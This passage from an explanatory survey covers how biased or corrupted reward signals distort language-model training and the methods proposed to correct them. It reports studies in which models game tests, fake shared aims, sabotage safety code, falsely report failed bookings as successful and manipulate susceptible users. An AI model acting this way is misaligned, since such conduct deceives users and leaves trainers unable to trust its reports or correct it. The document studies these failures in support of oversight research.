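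Memorisation may not be the only cause. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal, and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The paper argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, meaning how evenly it spreads its probability over possible outputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper attributes this to the prompt, which can bring out a skill the model already has, and to some random updates that happen to reinforce that skill.

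The starting scores are also open to question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that a model said to reason better after training should at least outscore the untrained model given a better prompt. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. The explanations all make a rise in benchmark score after training weak evidence that the checker was any good, but none implies that training with a J = 0 checker can give a model knowledge it lacks.

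### Cheating beyond the training tasks

An AI agent that writes code can often interfere with the tests, for example by ending the test program early with a code that signals success. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when training rewards such cheating. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

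The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the tests had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with users who had harmful goals, and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like evaluations, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour.

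The reweighting formulas could predict the cheating, but not its spread to other tasks. The prompt had an effect even though the reward for cheating was the same with and without it, so the reward alone can't explain what the model generalised. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers supplied the ideas for cheating and chose tasks on which it would work.

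Recent frontier models exploit tests. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model used bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate of the length of task the model can complete ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is counted. METR evaluated the finished model, so its results don't show whether faulty checkers in training taught the model to cheat.

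## When the system influences its own feedback

In the last section's example, an exploit lowered a checker's J from 0.78 to below zero even though the checker judged each answer exactly as it had before training. Only the mix of answers had changed. A policy can also change the feedback channel itself, so that the same answer gets a different signal after training than before. The bias then depends on the policy π as well as on the prompt and the response:

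signal(x, y) = V(x, y) + b(x, y, π) + ε

A trainer who measures the bias before training obtains b(x, y, π₀), where π₀ is the base policy. This value may be a poor estimate of the bias under the trained policy.

Error measurements can go out of date even when the raters stay the same. A reward model that can't reproduce the raters' choices exactly will fit them best on answers like those it was trained on, which an earlier policy wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that this reward model is generally no longer the best fit once the policy changes, even with unlimited comparisons of the earlier answers.

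A policy can influence its feedback in three ways. Its outputs can become training data, it can affect who rates it and what they compare, and it can alter the record of its reward. Evidence for the first includes a case from a deployed product, while evidence for the other two comes mostly from simulated users, deliberately altered models and theory.

### Outputs that become training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of ChatGPT models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the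 time.

The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting with instructions to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that setting.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was biased towards those words, scoring the outputs that contained them higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

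The bias explains the goblins in Nerdy responses. Trainers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The parameters that all prompts share can explain this increase, whereas the exponential weights treat each prompt separately and so can't account for it.

OpenAI also describes a loop through the training data. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain creature words. These words become more common in the model's outputs, and trainers then use some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The next model learns the habit by imitation. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and the investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

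OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of training data. By then, GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant.

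This is good evidence that a biased reward for a small part of a product can affect the rest of it and later models. It is weaker evidence about how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from shared parameters, because OpenAI describes no comparison with a model trained without the reused outputs.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how far a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others in small models. They fine-tuned models on example answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then tested them with other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others. After training with a playful-mentor prompt, the gap was about 62 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed with the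 training prompt.

On its own, that result suggests that the Nerdy habit should have spread less than it did. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training matters. After they fine-tuned a model on goblin mentions without a system prompt, sycophancy spread more widely when they later trained it with other prompts, and its gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. ChatGPT's models go through many stages of training, which may help explain why the Nerdy habit spread as far as it did. Reinforcement learning may also spread habits differently from the supervised fine-tuning in these tests.

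### How a habit grows over generations

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs show some habit, and each generation of training triples its odds. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 81 to 99 after four generations, when 45% of outputs show the habit.

In the false-belief example, agreement scores 0.2 higher in the signal, so a modest tilt strength of β = 5.5 would triple its odds. If each generation serves as the base policy for the next, the tilts add up, and four generations at β = 5.5 have the same effect as one at β = 22. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it measures distance only from the previous generation. In the calculation above, no generation has a KL divergence of more than 0.14 from its predecessor, but the fourth has a divergence of 1.39 from the original.

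Fresh human data slows the habit's growth and can limit it. The next table assumes that 1% of the human examples show the habit, that each generation first learns to reproduce its training data, and that optimisation then triples the odds of the habit.

| Generation | All data from the previous model | Half from the previous model | A quarter from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
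| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 45% | 14% | 6.0% |
| Eventually | 100% | 52% | 7.4% |

While the habit is rare, each generation roughly triples its share of the data. If less than a third of the data comes from the previous model, new human examples dilute the habit faster than training multiplies it, so it stays rare.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a general limit of this kind. Their training set grows each round by m examples that people labelled and k that the latest model labelled. If a model never shows more than δ more bias than its training data, the total increase in bias never exceeds

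δ × (m + k)/m

Tripling the odds raises a share by at most 27 percentage points. The limit is therefore about 54 points with equal numbers of human and model examples, close to the eventual rise of 51 points in the table, but there is no limit without human examples.

Whether reusing a model's outputs as training data amplifies a bias depends on how the model chooses them. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them labelled as nurses and one third as doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse", so the next dataset will contain too many nurses, whereas choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time leaves the proportion unchanged. In their experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition were much more stable when the models sampled their outputs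 than when they searched for the most probable text. Sampling alone would not have stopped the spread of the goblins, because a reward favoured them.

### Users whom the system can single out or change

When a model learns from its users' ratings, its prompts often contain information about the person who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model does with this information in four kinds of simulated conversation: therapy-like chats, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the model in training and also simulated most of the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, labelled the best-rated thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, and trained the model on those labels.

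When every user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged therapy users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error they could not see.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

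Even a small group of users can make harmful answers raise approval. As a simplified example, suppose 98% of users approve only of honest advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. Honest advice for everyone gets 98% approval, encouragement for everyone gets 2%, and a policy that gives each group what it approves of gets 100%. The trainer sees approval rise two points above the honest policy, and the whole gain comes from harmful encouragement given to the 2%. Here, knowing the average quality of the feedback does little to help the trainer predict how the policy will treat a minority it can recognise.

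In another environment, the model could change the raters themselves, which targeting doesn't do. Users there were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users tried it and gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because they built the link between the harmful choice and later ratings into the simulation.

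The harm was also hard to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, they scored no differently from it. Filtering could change the form of the harm. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

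The study involved no real users, so it shows that this kind of training can lead a model to target susceptible users, but not how often this happens in practice. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update five months later, but that is not evidence that the model singled out such users.

A system can also change its pool of raters by driving some of them away. Suppose 500 users want corrections and 500 want agreement, and the assistant always agrees. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second leave each month, then after six months about 131 and 368 remain. Support for agreement has risen from 50% to 74% of users although nobody has changed their mind. (The numbers are invented.)

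Raters may also change their minds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that RLHF usually treats preferences as fixed and disagreement as noise, whereas a rater's state may shift. Preference datasets seldom directly measure that state or what the rater has previously seen, so it is difficult to tell whether ratings changed because the answers improved or because raters grew used to a model's style.

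### Comparisons between a model's own answers

A model can influence preference data without knowing anything about its raters, because it writes the answers they compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned to give one of two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you". One was helpful and safe but mentioned "AI" unnecessarily often, and the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

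GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. A survey of 20 people gave similar results, 36.05% and 1.31%.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. The policy's good answers had mentioned "AI" so often that the reward model learned to reward the word itself, reversing GPT-4.1's slight bias against it.

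Reinforcement learning and training directly on the comparisons both raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The answers also improved by GPT-4.1's standards, so a trainer who measured only quality would have considered the training a success. The same method amplified nine other biases under best-of-N, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and self-preservation.

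However, these increases overstate the effect of the corrupted data. Hahm and colleagues also applied best-of-N with four independent reward models that did not favour "AI", and the word still became more common. The covariance formula predicts this result. If the good answers happen to contain "AI", any accurate reward for quality will also select for the word, even if the system has not influenced its feedback.

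A better test of that influence used two ordinary models whose better answers were no more likely to mention "AI". The researchers trained them with reward models fitted to the altered model's comparisons. Between the start of training and the point where answers were best, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. So corrupted preference data can affect a model that didn't help create it, though much less than the headline result suggests.

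A weaker link between the word and quality also amplified the bias, but there was no amplification without a link. Corrupted pairs were enough to amplify the bias when they made up 5% of a mix with ordinary preference data. Repeating the procedure eventually weakened the effect, because nearly every new answer contained "AI" and the comparisons no longer favoured it. However, answer quality then improved more slowly too.

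The mechanism doesn't require a plan, though the term "tampering" suggests one. The researchers created the link between a particular word and quality, and Hahm and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the phenomenon emerges in ordinary training.

### Records the system can alter

Sometimes a system can change what the trainer records without changing anyone's opinion. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this mathematically. The agent moves between states, and each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

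observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reads 1. C therefore turns every true reward into 1 in the shower, though it may leave the reward unchanged elsewhere. The robot's behaviour determines which state it is in, and therefore how accurate its feedback is.

No agent can reliably do well without some assumption about what the corruption can look like. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this theorem to human preferences. The proof pairs any possible world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both.

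Suppose the agent earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, where the best policy would earn M and the worst would earn m. In the mirror world, the agent earns t − G and the best policy would earn t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so the agent's regret is at least half that amount in at least one of the two worlds.

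Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do badly even if it knows its rewards may be false and tries to maximise the expected true reward. This can happen even when at most two states are corrupt and the agent can move freely between states. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that seems best, but the same observations may also fit a world in which that state is corrupt and truly the worst. In the worst case, with 100 possibly corrupt states, the agent could lose 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1, though in many other worlds it would choose well.

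The agent learns about each state's reward only when it is in that state, so it has no other observations that could expose a falsely high reward. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. In a simple example, there are two states, each truly worth 0 or 1, and corruption affects observations made from at most one of them.

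| | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled feedback | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require the observations from both states to be false. More generally, suppose observations from at most q states are corrupt. An agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because the observations from at least four of them must be correct, and four is a majority.

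In a recent coding experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a grader that accepted a test function written by the model, as long as the function ran without an error. An empty test could therefore earn full reward. After training, the model submitted a wrong solution with a test that passed automatically in 49.8% of its answers, up from zero. It did so in 53.6% of answers even when the prompt forbade it. Because the researchers chose a grader with a known flaw, the result shows how readily a small model learns to exploit such a flaw but doesn't measure how common these flaws are.

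The researchers detected the cheating by running separate tests that the model could not change. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the researchers observed the solution from a safe state. Cheating raised the training reward but had no effect on the results of the separate tests.

Decoupling works when the error depends on where the observation is made, as with the robot's sensor or the model's own test. It doesn't help with a bias that every observer shares, such as a preference for agreement. Everitt and colleagues note this limit in their own model, where an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

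## What can correct a biased channel

When all raters share a bias, a trainer can't separate it from the true value using the ratings alone, even by comparing raters. Correcting it takes other information, such as how often a checker errs or the right answers to a few questions. The methods below differ mainly in the information they require, and they fail when that information is wrong or incomplete.

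### Known error rates

Suppose an automatic checker accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.7. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two ways to use these rates. The first, backward correction, replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − f) / J

where f is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers. A pass then counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. The average corrected reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect checker.

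GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction because, with only two possible rewards, any rescaling that keeps a pass above a fail produces the same advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values straight to the optimiser.

The second method, forward correction, needs only the rate v at which the checker rejects right answers. A pass gets the weight v and a fail gets v − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the gap between them is J. Dividing by J magnifies random error when J is small, and this method avoids that division.

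Both corrections do less than their derivation suggests. Cai and colleagues assume that the checker has one fixed error rate for right answers and one for wrong answers. Under that assumption, the gradient from the uncorrected reward, which they call biased, already points the right way on average and is only scaled down by a factor of J. The forward weights are the original reward minus 0.8, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient. Any benefit must come from something else, such as less random error in the updates or the missing normalisation.

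Correction does seem to help somewhat. In a test with real checker errors, Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, which tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected format. A small language model re-examined a random sample of the rejected answers, and the share it overturned gave a running estimate of v. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

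| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Forward correction beat the plain rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Appeals alone, which reward the overturned answers but leave the weights unchanged, did worse than the plain checker on three of the four models.

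The corrections also tolerate some error in the estimated rates. In simulations where the true v was 0.2, forward correction performed about equally well with any estimate from 0.1 to 0.3. Backward correction lost accuracy when the researchers overestimated the rates, because it then divided by too small a number.

In another simulation, the checker rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Uncorrected training lowered the smaller Qwen model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while forward correction raised it to 31.9%. Since J was positive for both kinds of format, uncorrected training should still have improved the model, though more slowly. The decline is another hint that part of forward correction's benefit comes from replacing GRPO's normalisation.

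Neither correction helps if some wrong answers score higher than right ones. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 90% of right answers and every instance of one exploit, with f = 0.118 and J = 0.782. After backward correction, right answers average a reward of 1.00 and the exploit gets 1.13, so the policy still learns the exploit. To prevent this, the trainer needs the error rate for that kind of answer, not just the average over all wrong answers.

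### Trusted labels

A trusted label is a judgement accurate enough to stand in for the true value, such as one from an expert with no time limit. In an audit, the trainer collects trusted labels for a sample of answers and averages the differences between these labels and the ordinary ratings.

Suppose raters overrate answers that agree with the user by an average of 0.2, and the amount varies across answers with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average over n agreeing answers is 1/√n. At n = 100 this is 0.1, so the bias equals two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. The measured average would fall below that threshold about half the time. With 400 labels, it would exceed the threshold about 98% of the time.

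Now suppose the bias affects only 1% of cases, such as answers to users with a false belief about a drug. If cases are chosen at random, the trainer needs about 10,000 labels to get 100 relevant ones. The trainer must also know to examine these cases separately, because the bias averaged over all cases is only 0.002, and finding it would take a million labels.

A trainer who doesn't know where to look could divide the cases into 100 equally common kinds and test each one, but about five kinds would pass the threshold by chance. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors removes most of these false alarms and requires about 300 labels per kind, or 30,000 in all.

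Flagging the suspect cases in advance reduces the number of labels needed. A perfect flag brings it back to 100, the same kind of saving as in Gaikwad's oracle result. If an imperfect flag marks 80% of the relevant cases and 5% of the others, about 14% of flagged cases are relevant, and 720 labels are enough. Gaikwad suggests training such a flag on a small audit set, but gives only a plan for testing this, not results. The flag will also miss some relevant cases, and the bias may be largest in those.

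An audit describes the policy's answers at the time the trainer collected them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates these systems' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If so, the trainer needs to repeat the audit on the trained policy, using labels from people or tests that don't miss the same mistakes.

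### Trusted checks on evaluators

A few trusted answers can also show which evaluators to believe. In Ghasemi and Crowley's method, every evaluator starts with the same weight, and the learner is rewarded with the weighted average of their ratings. Occasionally the learner compares the ratings with a known value and updates each evaluator's weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × |rating − known value|)

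The number η sets how fast trust changes. The learner then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

In the false-belief example, suppose four of five evaluators add 0.8 for agreement and the fifth is truthful. Their unweighted average is 1.04 for an agreeing answer and 1.0 for a correcting answer. Suppose also that each biased evaluator misses the known value by 0.8 more than the truthful one does, and that η is 0.5. Each check then multiplies the ratio of biased to truthful weight by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. After one check, the agreeing answer's score falls to 0.98, so the correcting answer ranks first. After 15 checks, the four biased evaluators together have less than 1% of the weight.

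Ghasemi and Crowley claim that the method finds the best policy even when 80% of evaluators are biased. Besides the hopping robot described earlier, they tested it on a repeated choice among ten actions and in a small grid world. In the grid world, the biased evaluators praised a worthless "candy" square and played down the danger of lava. The learner had access to the true penalty for stepping into lava, and it soon stopped relying on their feedback.

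Methods that rely on agreement between evaluators fail when most evaluators are biased. Taking the median rating doesn't help, because the biased majority determines the median. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing annotators with one another, failed once biased evaluators were in the majority. Ghasemi and Crowley's own method did no better than a plain average when every evaluator was biased.

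The method also depends heavily on what the checks cover. Checks about lava exposed a bias towards candy only because the experimenters made the same evaluators wrong about both. A human rater who favours answers that agree with the user may judge arithmetic perfectly, and would keep full weight if the checks were all arithmetic. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that an adversary must reduce its bias to keep its influence, but the proof assumes that the checks measure the true reward with only random error. They say the main limitation is that the checks must be designed by hand, and they didn't test the method on language models.

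### A penalty for a named bias

If the trainer knows which behaviour the raters overrate, the simplest correction is to subtract something from its reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement with a false belief. For one prompt, it is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. When the trainer subtracts λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, the two kinds have equal average weight and agreement stays at its original level. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that RLHF would otherwise produce.

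In the false-belief example, the penalty λ is 0.2 at every β, because agreeing answers score 1.2 and correcting ones score 1.0. With this penalty, the assistant still agrees 30% of the time. A penalty equal to the whole bias of 0.8 would reduce agreement to 0.1% at β = 10. The smaller penalty stops amplification but leaves most of the bias in the reward. The trainer can calculate λ from the reward model's scores, but would have to know the size of the bias to remove the rest.

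Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This penalty prevents agreement from increasing on average across those prompts, though it may still increase on some.

The penalty requires a detector of agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Without a way to tell which beliefs are false, the assistant would also lose reward for agreeing with users who are right, and in much of the preference data the preference for agreement was mostly a preference for agreeing with such users. The detector must also stay reliable under optimisation. Suppose it misses the 1% of the base policy's answers that agree only by implication. These score 1.2 while all other answers now score 1.0, so strong enough training makes the missed answers the majority, as in the earlier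 case of a policy that agreed only 1% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues warn of this problem and say their analysis of the penalty is still theoretical. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No experiment has yet measured what the minimal penalty saves compared with a cruder one.

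### When removing one bias strengthens another

Raters and reward models often favour several features at once, and penalising one can push the policy towards the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, they subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
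|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a trainer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models favour the more confident wording that results. The result counts as substitution by their definition, because another unwanted feature changed and the true objective did not improve. Overconfidence may have caused the drop in accuracy elsewhere, or shorter answers may have left less room for reasoning.

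The same penalty could in principle favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for model and prompt. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the trainer knows the true value of every answer in the set. Suppose a corrected reward no longer favours length but still overrates confident guesses. Training will mostly improve a base policy that rarely guesses, but will make one that guesses often guess even more. The score on the fixed set is the same in both cases, because the set doesn't show which answers the base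 policy gives.

A re-examination of a published length correction shows a related problem. With all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correction left the four strongest reward models favouring short answers. Three of them favoured short answers more strongly than they had originally favoured long ones.

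Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward, at least briefly or with best-of-N, and then measuring correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating this with at least two base policies. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. Their test can rule out such a shift only among the features it measures.

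### Limits on optimisation pressure

A trainer who can't correct the signal can optimise it less, using a KL penalty, a small N in best-of-N or early stopping. In the false-belief example, the agreeing answer still scores higher, so weaker optimisation does less damage but still moves the policy in the wrong direction.

Early stopping is more useful when the true value first rises and then falls. To decide when to stop, the trainer needs either trusted measurements to find the peak or a known limit on how far the signal can differ from the objective. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses such a limit.

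Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee based on the correlation r between signal and true value under the base policy. They call optimisation of a positively correlated signal reward hacking if the true value ends up below that of the base policy. Their bound uses the χ² divergence (chi-squared), which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under the new policy π, minus 1. If σ_V and σ_S are the standard deviations of the true value and the signal under the base policy, then

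(gain in true value)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in signal)/σ_S − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The earlier example with useless, correcting and agreeing answers, each equally likely at first, has a correlation of 0.70. For two points on the path of steepest ascent, the bound gives:

| Policy | Gain in signal | χ² divergence | Change in true value is at least | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useless answers, 55% agreeing | 0.38 | 0.51 | +0.12 | +0.21 |
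| Always agreeing | 0.47 | 2 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

A trainer who knew the correlation could safely accept the first policy without measuring its true value, but the bound no longer rules out harm from the second.

The χ² divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more than the KL divergence does. This matters because a policy can exploit heavy-tailed errors while staying within a KL limit. The two heavy-tailed policies described earlier have KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.0017, but χ² divergences of about 100 and 10,000.

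For tasks with several steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to changes in how often the policy reaches each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step led to very unhealthy glucose levels. Penalising changes in the doses gave no improvement over the base policy, whose true reward was about −72,600. Penalising changes in how often each situation was reached raised the true reward to about −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on it directly. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two penalties are equivalent.

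In the RLHF test, a large reward model stood in for the true objective and a small one supplied the training signal. The true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty, so the choice of divergence mattered much less than having a penalty. Both penalty results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a trainer with only the signal couldn't identify. The two reward models may also share human biases, which the test would not show.

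A trainer can use the bound to avoid reward hacking, but it doesn't guarantee that any policy will improve on the base policy. It also concerns the average true value, so if false beliefs occur in 5% of prompts and the signal works well on the rest, the average may rise while the assistant agrees with more false beliefs. In the false-belief example alone, the correlation is −1 and the bound doesn't apply. The trainer also needs trusted labels to estimate r, because r is a correlation with the true value.

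### Several judges

Suppose three reward models each greatly overrate 1% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only one wrong answer in a million, so a trainer who uses the lowest of the three scores will rarely overrate a wrong answer. If all three overrate the same answers, the lowest score is still far too high for one wrong answer in a hundred. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble share errors.

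When K judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as this many independent judges would:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, a panel with that correlation would never be worth more than 4.8 independent judges, however many were added. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in juries that ask one model repeatedly, so even an unlimited jury of this kind is worth at most about 1.5 independent judges. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt.

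A majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also reports that the best judge beat the panel, and that established ways of combining votes didn't close the gap.

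These studies measure evaluation and question answering. Shared errors should matter more in training, because the policy can learn to produce answers that fool all the judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy, identify the mistakes they share and choose a voting method. The trainer therefore still needs trusted labels, though using many judges may reduce the number required.

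### Assisted judgement

Another approach is to help the judge. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human or a weaker model. Each has an incentive to point out the other's omissions, so a judge with little time may find mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Debate addresses errors caused by missing information or time, but it helps less when the judge has all the evidence and still prefers the wrong answer.

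Benjamin Hilton and Irving took up this second problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute. In theoretical models of debate, a large question breaks down into many small ones that a human could answer. The debaters argue over which small questions matter, so the human has to answer only a few. Random errors in these answers can average out, but a systematic error may decide the whole debate.

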